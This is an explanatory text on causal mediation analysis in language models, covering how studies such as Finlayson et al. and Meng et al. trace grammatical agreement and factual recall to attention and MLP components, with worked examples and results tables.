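# Causal mediation analysis of grammatical knowledge in language models

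## What is subject-verb agreement, and how is its cause inside a model measured?

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches its subject's number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, follow this rule most of the time, although nobody programs it into them. Causal mediation analysis is a method for finding which parts of a model carry the subject's number to the verb. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed it to separate the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that does not. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the sentence's subject, the outcome is the choice of verb, and the intermediate step is one of the model's internal components.

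Studies of how models recall facts have pointed to MLP components in the middle layers, which has encouraged the idea that MLPs are a general store of knowledge. If that idea is right, grammatical knowledge should be there too.

### Agreement, attractors and minimal pairs

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) opens with the sentence "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins". The verb is singular because its subject is "key", but anyone who matched it to the nearest noun, "cabinets", would write "are". Linguists call a noun like "cabinets" an attractor. Some authors use the term only for nouns that stand between the subject and verb and differ from the subject in number. Finlayson and colleagues use it for any non-subject noun that might influence the verb, including one that comes before the subject. In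 "the friend that the lawyers like", the verb "like" agrees with "lawyers", and "friend" is the attractor.

Sentences without an attractor are weak evidence about grammar. A speaker can get "The key is" right either by working out the structure of the sentence or by copying the number of the last noun. With an attractor between the subject and the verb, the two strategies give different verbs. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied this test to neural networks. A high overall score on ordinary text proves little, because a network they trained only on the nouns of Wikipedia sentences, in order, still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time.

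Their main network was an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers. After explicit training on verb number, it had an overall error rate of 0.83%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. A rule that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get all of those sentences wrong. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn such rules. That conclusion has not held up for later models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that large language models reliably tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and examines how the models represent the difference.

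To study how a model handles agreement, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets" have the same attractor, word order and distance to the verb, and differ only in the number of the subject. If the model shifts its preference from "is" to "are", the subject's number caused the shift. Finlayson and colleagues built their pairs from templates, with 300 prompts for each sentence structure, instead of collecting them from real text, because a model may have memorised word combinations that occur often in its training data. Other minimal pairs consist of two whole sentences, one grammatical and one not. The benchmark BLiMP, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues use, has 1,000 such pairs for each of 67 English constructions.

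### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. If every word is one token, "The key to the cabinets" becomes five vectors, one at each position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2, the model family used in much of the early work on agreement, has between 12 and 48 layers in its standard sizes.

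Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and each block adds its output to what is already there. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

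An attention block moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads. For a given position, each head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream.

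After "The key to the cabinets", the model predicts the verb at the position of "cabinets", but the information that the subject is singular enters at the position of "key". MLPs can't move information between positions, so at least one attention head has to. After "The athlete", the model predicts the verb at the subject's own position, so no information has to move between positions. In either case, an early MLP might turn the subject noun into a general signal for "singular", and a late one might turn that signal into a higher score for "is". These examples don't settle how the work is divided between the blocks or how many components are involved.

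The word "neuron" causes trouble here, because papers use it for two different things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that sorts interpretability research by the type of component each study examines, complains that the basic causal units are often left undefined. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve "neuron" for a value inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function. In symbols, an MLP computes

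MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

and the neurons in this sense are the entries of g(x W_in). "Hidden MLP neuron" is an unambiguous name for them. The entries of the vector that comes out of the block, or out of the whole layer, are output coordinates, and several of the early agreement papers mean these when they write "neurons". Finlayson and colleagues give the number of neurons per layer as the embedding size, 768 for GPT-2 Small and 1,600 for GPT-2 XL. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, count 9,984 neurons in a 12-layer model and 25,600 in a 24-layer one. Those totals equal 13 × 768 and 25 × 1,024: the model's width, once for every layer and once more for the initial word vectors. "Unit" serves as a neutral word where the difference does not matter.

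The choice between measuring hidden MLP neurons and MLP output coordinates often matters, for two reasons. The first is that hidden neurons have a better chance of being individually meaningful, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. If someone rotated the output vectors of a linear layer and built the reverse rotation into the next matrix, the network would compute exactly what it did before, but each coordinate would hold a different mixture of information. Little prevents this for output coordinates, whereas rotating the hidden neurons would change the result because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. On agreement sentences, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

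The second reason bears directly on whether MLPs store grammar. A layer's output is the residual stream, which contains the contributions of every attention head and MLP so far. A strong effect at an output coordinate in layer 15 therefore shows that information about the subject's grammatical number passes through that coordinate, but not which attention head or MLP added it.

### From a drug trial to a language model

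Before mediation analysis, researchers studied grammar in models in two main ways. A behavioural test compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" without examining the model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the subject's number, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Mediation analysis connects the internals to the output by changing the internals and measuring how the output changes.

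*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the standard example, a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's total effect on recovery therefore combines its direct effect with its effect through aspirin. The natural indirect effect is how much recovery would change if patients who weren't given the drug took the amount of aspirin they would have taken while on it. The natural direct effect is how much recovery would change if patients were given the drug but their aspirin intake stayed at its untreated level.

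Natural effects differ from controlled effects, for which the experimenter sets the same aspirin dose for everybody. Pearl illustrates how much the two can differ with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient, because holding aspirin at its untreated level means taking the drug without aspirin, which doesn't work. A controlled experiment that fixed aspirin at a full dose would show a benefit. If aspirin by itself does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment as a whole works. Direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the total effect when the treatment and the mediator interact, and such interactions are to be expected throughout a neural network.

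In medicine, natural effects are also hard to measure, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time. This problem doesn't arise with a language model, because a researcher can run it on both versions of a sentence, store every internal value, and copy any of them from one run into the other.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using it to study gender bias. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". In their worked example, the probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect,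 they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave a chosen component, the mediator, the value it had taken in the run with "man". The mediators included attention heads and, at the position of the profession word, single output coordinates. They tested 17 templates and 169 professions and described the effects as sparse, with a small share of the components accounting for most of the result.

### Total and indirect effects for agreement

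Gender bias is a preference that a fair model should lack. With agreement the preference is correct and should be strong, but the calculation carries over almost unchanged. Finlayson and colleagues start from the ratio

y = p(wrong form) / p(right form)

For "The key to the cabinets" this is p(are)/p(is), and a value below 1 means that the model favours the correct verb. Their intervention, swap-number, turns "key" into "keys" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The labels "right" and "wrong" stay with the original sentence, so y is still p(are)/p(is), and in a competent model it should now lie above 1. The total effect is

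TE = y(swapped sentence) / y(original sentence) − 1

For the natural indirect effect of a component z, the sentence does not change:

NIE(z) = y(original sentence, with z taken from the swapped run) / y(original sentence) − 1

This takes three runs. The researcher runs the original sentence and records y, runs the swapped sentence and stores the value of z, and then runs the original sentence again with the stored value in place of z's original value. Later layers compute their values from the altered state, which may change y. The reported figures are averages over many prompts and verbs. A positive indirect effect means that the component shifts the model toward the verb form that agrees with its subject, and a negative one means that it shifts the model toward the other form.

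Swapping the singular sentence into the plural gives the same total effect as swapping the plural into the singular, because both depend on the same two probability ratios. The total effect measures how confident the model is across the two sentences together, so it cannot be used to tell whether singular or plural subjects are harder. For that, Finlayson and colleagues use 1/y on each sentence separately. The total effect also differs from accuracy. A model that gave the right verb a probability of 51% and the wrong one 49% in every sentence would always choose correctly, but its total effect would be close to zero.

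Copying values from one run into another is called activation patching, and the natural indirect effect is activation patching with the other half of a minimal pair as the source. Ferrando and colleagues list this beside three other ways of disturbing a component:

- Swapping gives the component the value it takes on a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with a subject of the other number.
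- Zeroing sets the component's value to zero, whether or not it ever takes that value on real text.
- Averaging replaces the value with its mean over many inputs, which erases what is particular to the sentence at hand.
- Adding noise perturbs the input at random and uses the value that the component takes on the perturbed input.

These methods measure different things. If a head raised the score of "is" by the same amount in every sentence, swapping would leave its value unchanged and show no effect, while zeroing would show a large one. Such a head influences the verb but carries no information about the subject. Zeroing and noise can also push a model into states that no real sentence produces, and the choice of disturbance can change the results, which complicates any comparison between grammar and facts.

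### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. On the prompt "The athlete", a model gives "is" a probability of 40% and "are" 1%, so y is 0.01/0.40 = 0.025. On "The athletes", it gives "is" 2% and "are" 40%, so y is 20. The total effect is 20/0.025 − 1 = 799. A total effect this large is plausible, since Finlayson and colleagues report values in the thousands for some simple sentences. A researcher then runs the model on "The athlete" again, but patches a single unit with its value from "The athletes", and y rises from 0.025 to 0.030. The indirect effect of this unit is 0.030/0.025 − 1 = 0.2.

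| Run (invented numbers) | y | Effect as a ratio change | Natural log of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The athlete" | 0.025 | 0 | −3.69 |
| "The athlete", one unit patched | 0.030 | 0.2 | −3.51 |
| "The athletes" | 20 | 799 | 3.00 |

How important the unit appears depends on the scale. Its effect of 0.2 is 0.025% of the full effect of 799, which is negligible. On a log scale, patching the unit produces a change of 0.18 out of a full change of 6.68 (from −3.69 to 3.00). This share is about 2.7%, more than a hundred times as large, and would be remarkable for one unit among thousands.

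The log scale is arguably better here. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so the log of y is the logit of the wrong form minus the logit of the right form. Arora and colleagues use this difference, with the sign reversed, as their measure. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and contributions that add in the logits multiply in y. The same pattern is known in medical statistics. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) notes that, for risk ratios, the total effect is the product of the direct and indirect effects, so their logs add. This rule is exact only if the indirect effect is measured with the treatment switched on, but the agreement studies measure it with the original sentence in place.

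Suppose the model has 37 units like the patched one, each of which multiplies y by 1.2 regardless of the others. Together they multiply y by about 850, enough to flip the verb and account for the entire total effect of 799. Their separate indirect effects add up to only 37 × 0.2 = 7.4, even though the units act independently and the search has found all of them. The gap between 7.4 and 799 is therefore not evidence that the search missed important components or that the units reinforce one another in some complicated way.

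The gap appears in real data. Vig and colleagues summed the indirect effects of all single neurons in each of five sizes of GPT-2 and got totals between 2.1 and 6.8. When they patched all neurons at once, the effect was between 96.9 and 225.2. They took this as a sign that neurons work synergistically, but some of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratio changes. In GPT-2 Small, the joint effect was 112.3, a log ratio of about 4.7, and the single effects summed to 4.0. For small effects the log ratio and the ratio change are nearly equal, so most of the gap closes on a log scale. In GPT-2 XL, the log ratio of the joint effect is 5.4 and the single effects sum to 2.9, so a larger gap remains. This check is rough because the log of an average is not the average of the logs, and there may well be real synergy in addition to the effect of the scale.

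In the same study, Vig and colleagues inferred that attention heads, unlike neurons, work largely independently, because the sum of the heads' separate effects came within 0.7% to 11.3% of their joint effect. But they tested the heads on another dataset, where the total effects were about 1 or less. When ratios change that little, adding the separate effects and multiplying them give similar results, so the contrast between cooperating neurons and independent heads is less secure than it appears.

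Averaging over sentences adds another distortion, because a ratio change can rise without limit but can't fall below −1. If a unit multiplies y by 10 in half of the prompts and divides it by 10 in the other half, its indirect effects are 9 and −0.9. Their average is about 4, so the unit appears to strongly support agreement, even though its average effect on the log scale is zero. A few prompts with extreme ratios can dominate a reported mean in the same way.

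Even on a log scale, effects in different layers overlap when the mediators are output coordinates, so adding them up counts the same signal several times. Patching all coordinates of the initial word vector at the subject's position amounts to changing the word, so that layer alone reproduces the total effect. The residual stream then carries much of the same information into the next layer, where patching measures it again. Vig and colleagues observed that a coordinate with a large effect in one layer often had a similar effect in the next.

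Redundancy distorts the sum in the other direction. If two heads both carry the subject's number to the verb and either is enough, patching one changes little, so both may look unimportant. Ferrando and colleagues describe a related problem, in which later components compensate for the disturbance of an earlier one. Patching components in groups helps with redundancy. Vig and colleagues ranked neurons by their individual effects and patched the top ones together. In GPT-2 Small, patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. Finlayson and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and left groups to future work.

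## What did causal tracing find for facts?

The best-known evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts comes from a mediation analysis. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers gave it 1,000 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", followed by "Seattle". They describe each fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in downtown) and an object (Seattle). The subject is the entity the fact is about, which need not be the grammatical subject of the sentence.

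### Three runs of the same prompt

Meng and colleagues call their method causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the ordinary prompt, and the researchers store all of its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens and leave the other words alone. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of word vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which entity the sentence concerns.
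3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the value from the clean run.

Causal tracing measures effects as differences in the probability of the correct object, whereas the agreement studies use ratio changes. The total effect is the clean run's probability minus the corrupted run's, and the indirect effect of a state is the restored run's probability minus the corrupted run's. A large indirect effect means that restoring one state is enough to recover much of the correct object's probability, but not that the model would fail without that state.

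On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effects were:

| What the researchers restored | Token | Centre of the effect | Indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream state | Last token of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
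| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | Layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | Not stated | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | Layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The value of 8.0 follows from the reported probability after restoration, 16.5%. The reported figure of 8.7 is less certain, because an appendix lists the probability after restoring that state as 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5.

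Strong effects at the last token of the prompt are expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The new finding, according to Meng and colleagues, is a strong effect many layers earlier, at the end of the subject's name, to which MLPs contribute much more than attention does.

They tested the role of the MLPs in a second experiment. They restored a state at the last subject token but held the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values, so that the restored information could not pass through them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. The prediction must therefore depend on what the MLPs between those layers do. Holding the attention blocks at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

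The effect is more spread out than the phrase "mid-layer MLPs" suggests. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had a negligible effect, so the researchers restored ten layers at a time, about a fifth of the model. Restoring attention at the last token of the prompt had a larger effect than restoring the MLPs at the subject. The position that matters also varies between facts. For "Windows Media Player", the first word triggered recall of the manufacturer, and the last word contributed little.

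Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In both models, attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token than in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that attention may store some of the facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name more quickly.

### MLPs as key-value memories

Meng and colleagues proposed from these traces that each mid-layer MLP takes in a vector identifying the subject and outputs properties of that subject memorised in training. In their account, the outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

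The proposal builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which starts from the observation that the formula for an MLP can be split into a sum over its hidden neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is the neuron's column in the first matrix and vᵢ is its row in the second. If the input x matches the key kᵢ, the neuron activates and adds its value vᵢ to the residual stream. The paper conjectures that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text and that the value represents the words likely to follow it.

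The sum follows from algebra and holds for any MLP of this form, whatever the model has learned. It would describe a neuron whose key detects plural nouns and whose value raises the score of "are" as well as it describes one that links the Space Needle to Seattle. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

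### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether the MLPs store facts in their weights. It changes only the second matrix of the MLP in one layer. They treat this whole matrix, W, as a memory that maps key vectors to value vectors, rather than looking for a single neuron that holds the fact. A key is now the full set of hidden activations. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

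First it computes the key k\*, by averaging the hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over several texts that end with the name. Next it searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A penalty in the search discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. Finally it updates the matrix, with vectors written as columns:

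W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. For another key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps this number small for most other keys.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false claims, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answer should have stayed the same, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the model prefer the false answer, but for similar subjects the model then preferred the true answer only 40.4% of the time.

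When Meng and colleagues varied the layer and token of the edit, the new facts generalised best at the last subject token, with a peak at layer 18. This is close to the peak in the traces, and they took this as confirmation of their account. The edits work in only one direction. For example, changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's landmark. The experiments also cover only facts about named entities, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

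### Attention extracts the answer

The Space Needle has many properties, and the MLPs at the end of its name may have to act before the sentence indicates which one is relevant. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined how the model selects one. The paper used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and arrived at a three-step account.

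**The model enriches the subject with related attributes.** Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into scores for words and inspected the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top words were attributes of the subject, judged by whether they appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Setting the outputs of ten early MLPs to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

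**The relation moves to the last token.** The researchers blocked attention from the last token to other positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers than blocking attention to the subject did.

**Attention extracts the attribute.** Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block had the final answer as the top word in its output at the last token for 68.2% of the facts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy a word that was already prominent.

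In 30.2% of these attention events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute. This suggests that attention heads store part of the factual knowledge. The evidence depends on translating internal vectors into words, which is approximate and least reliable in early layers. The blocking experiments don't depend on this translation, and they support the order in which relation and subject reach the last token.

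Geva and colleagues also attribute the enrichment to early MLPs, and contrast this with previous work's focus on middle layers. Part of the difference is in which layers count as "early" or "middle", because layer 17 of 48 is only about a third of the way through the model.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing by averaging over many facts. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, it should predict the best layer for editing that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on individual facts.

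They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one with ROME at several layers. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

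ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for causal tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Other factors could have explained the rest, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results and editing success were most closely related when the model was trained to give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

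Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that MLP states at the last subject token are important. They explain the editing results by proposing that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing shows which states carry a fact in the unedited model, and editing shows where someone can change the output. This partly fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but the edits also succeeded far outside the middle layers.

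Later researchers have mostly worked with the objection instead of disputing it. Geva and colleagues cite it as a reason to study how models retrieve facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites it as a reason to test edits directly across layers, in both a transformer and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The paper also notes that ROME can treat any linear transformation as an associative memory, and it applies ROME to matrices that aren't part of a transformer's MLP. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited component already held the fact.

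### Newer models

The 2022 and 2023 studies used GPT models that are now old. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing with 100 facts on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs again had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had large effects, and in some models its effects were larger than those of the MLPs.

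The test that holds a block at its corrupted values gave a different picture. Choe and colleagues applied it to the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how far the indirect effect fell:

| Model | Attention held at corrupted values | MLP held at corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

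By this measure, MLPs matter more in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. When they instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, early attention was important in most Qwen models and in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the difference doesn't match model families exactly.

Early attention may matter only because it gathers the tokens of a name, as Meng and colleagues suggested for GPT-J. In that case, zeroing it would damage recall even if the facts were stored elsewhere. Choe and colleagues recommend that people editing Qwen models target attention more than MLPs, but they tested no edits, and the results of Hase and colleagues give reason to doubt their inference.

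Work on single neurons in 2026 again suggests that MLPs are involved in recalling facts, including in Qwen. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for hidden MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. They took the best candidate for each of 200 well-known entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

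They then multiplied each neuron's activation by a negative number, which reverses its contribution. For 131 of the 200 entities, this impaired recall of facts about that entity but left recall about other entities largely unaffected. Reversing Barack Obama's neuron lowered his recall score from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

Yona and colleagues also replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated that entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the model's five most likely next words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

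This is far more concentrated than anything in the original traces. But the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may make the result look stronger than it is. The causal evidence was also weaker in the other six models. And the neurons seem to identify an entity and give access to facts about it, so the facts themselves may be stored elsewhere.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 disagree about what the MLP does. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct MLPs that store nearly as many facts as their parameters can hold. Inside a small transformer, these MLPs supply the right answers on an artificial recall task, and replacing one MLP with another changes the stored facts. The experiments show that an MLP can store facts efficiently, but they don't show where an ordinary pretrained model stores them.

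In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on invented facts, and the models learned another way to recall them. Each subject's vector contained all of its attributes added together, and the MLP selected the one specified by the relation. When the researchers gave the subjects suitable new vectors for an entirely new set of facts, the same MLP retrieved those facts without further training, because it had learned how to select an attribute and the facts themselves were in the subject vectors.

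Disabling such an MLP would disrupt recall, even though the MLP stores none of the facts. But the selector account doesn't apply directly to the traces in GPT-2 XL. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation comes after "Needle", so the MLPs at "Needle" can't use it to select a fact. They could still build the combined vector from which later layers select, as Geva and colleagues' enrichment step would suggest.

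### Five features to look for in grammar

If models handled subject-verb agreement as they appear to handle facts, experiments on agreement should show five features:

- **Middle layers.** The effect of the subject's number would peak before the upper layers, roughly a third of the way through a model like GPT-2 XL. The evidence from newer models would also allow an earlier peak.
- **MLPs over attention.** Changing MLP outputs at the subject would affect the verb more than changing attention outputs there. The comparison has to be made at the subject, because attention must carry the number to a distant verb in any case.
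- **The subject's token position.** In "The key to the cabinets", a strong effect would appear at "key" in earlier layers than at "cabinets". A prompt like "The athlete" can't show this, because the subject is also the last token.
- **Concentration in few units.** A small set of hidden MLP neurons would account for most of the effect. This is the least secure feature of the factual result, since Meng and colleagues restored whole blocks over ten layers and the clearest evidence for single neurons comes from one model.
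- **Editability.** A small change to one MLP's weights would make a chosen noun take the other verb form in new sentences, while other nouns kept theirs. Success would show that the MLP can control agreement, but after Hase and colleagues' results it could not by itself show that the model normally keeps the information there.

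## Which layers carry agreement in GPT-2 and similar models?

Finlayson and colleagues found in 2021 that the layers that carry agreement in GPT-2 depend on whether anything stands between the subject and the verb. When the verb directly follows its subject, units in the top layers have the largest effects. When even one word separates the two, the effects peak at the initial word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. But part of the contrast follows from how a transformer passes information between tokens, and would also appear in a model with only one mechanism.

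### Six sentence structures

The prompts came from templates for six structures. Some have an attractor between the subject and the verb, or before the subject. Others have one or two adverbs between the subject and the verb but no additional noun.

| Structure | Example | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | Nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The friend (that) the lawyers like | Nothing, but an attractor comes first |
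| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | One adverb |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Two adverbs and "and" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | A phrase with an attractor |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer (that) the parents love confuses | A clause with an attractor |

Finlayson and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each structure at random from all possible combinations of nouns and verbs. They tested five sizes of GPT-2: the four standard ones, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers, and DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with six. For comparison, they also tested Transformer-XL, which processes text from left to right like GPT-2 but can use a longer stretch of preceding text, and XLNet, which was trained on the words of its texts in many different orders. As a control, they ran the same tests on models with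 random weights. The total effects were always close to zero, so the real models' preferences come from training.

### How strongly do the models prefer the right verb?

In the two structures where the verb directly follows its subject, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the model. These numbers are easier to read with the measure that Finlayson and colleagues call the grammaticality margin, G = 1/y, which is the probability of the right verb form divided by that of the wrong one. For a given pair of sentences,

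TE = G(singular subject) × G(plural subject) − 1

If a model did equally well on both sentences, a total effect of 1,000 would mean that it gave the right form about 32 times the probability of the wrong one. A total effect of 5,000 would mean about 71 times the probability.

Total effects showed no tendency to increase with model size. The researchers had expected them to, because larger models choose the right verb form more often. In sentences with adverbs, the two smallest models had the largest effects. In sentences with an attractor between subject and verb, GPT-2 Medium usually had the largest effect, except when the attractor was a plural noun in a relative clause. A larger model may get more sentences right without being more confident about the ones a small model also gets right.

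Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the total effect, even though they also increased the distance between the two. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb signals an upcoming verb, and that this raises the probability of the right form more than that of the wrong one. In a follow-up test, adverbs raised the probability of both forms, but the increases looked similar on a log scale, and equal log increases leave the ratio y unchanged. The test therefore shows that adverbs make verbs more likely, but it doesn't explain why the total effect grows. A few prompts with extreme ratios might explain it, since the reported figure is an average of ratio changes.

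Attractors between the subject and verb lowered the total effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the prepositional phrase "behind the cars" reduced the grammaticality margin, while two adverbs joined by "and", which take up the same number of words, barely changed it. The type of intervening material therefore matters more than its length. Attractors reduced the margin even when they matched the subject in number, but mismatched attractors reduced it more. In relative clauses, plural attractors lowered the total effect more than singular ones.

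An attractor before the subject had a different effect, which depended on whether the attractor was singular or plural. If it was singular, as in "the friend that the lawyers like", the margin fell only slightly. If it was plural, as in "the friends that the lawyer likes", the margin fell sharply for singular subjects but rose sharply for plural ones, the only case in which an attractor made agreement easier than in a simple sentence.

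In every structure, the margin was higher for plural subjects than for singular ones. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may treat the plural verb as the default, because English marks only the singular form, with an "s". A simpler possible explanation is that the plural form "admire" is also the form that follows "to", "can" or "I", so it appears in many more contexts and a model may give it a somewhat higher score everywhere. Such a preference would multiply the plural margin by some factor and divide the singular margin by the same factor, so it would cancel in the product of the two and leave the total effects unchanged.

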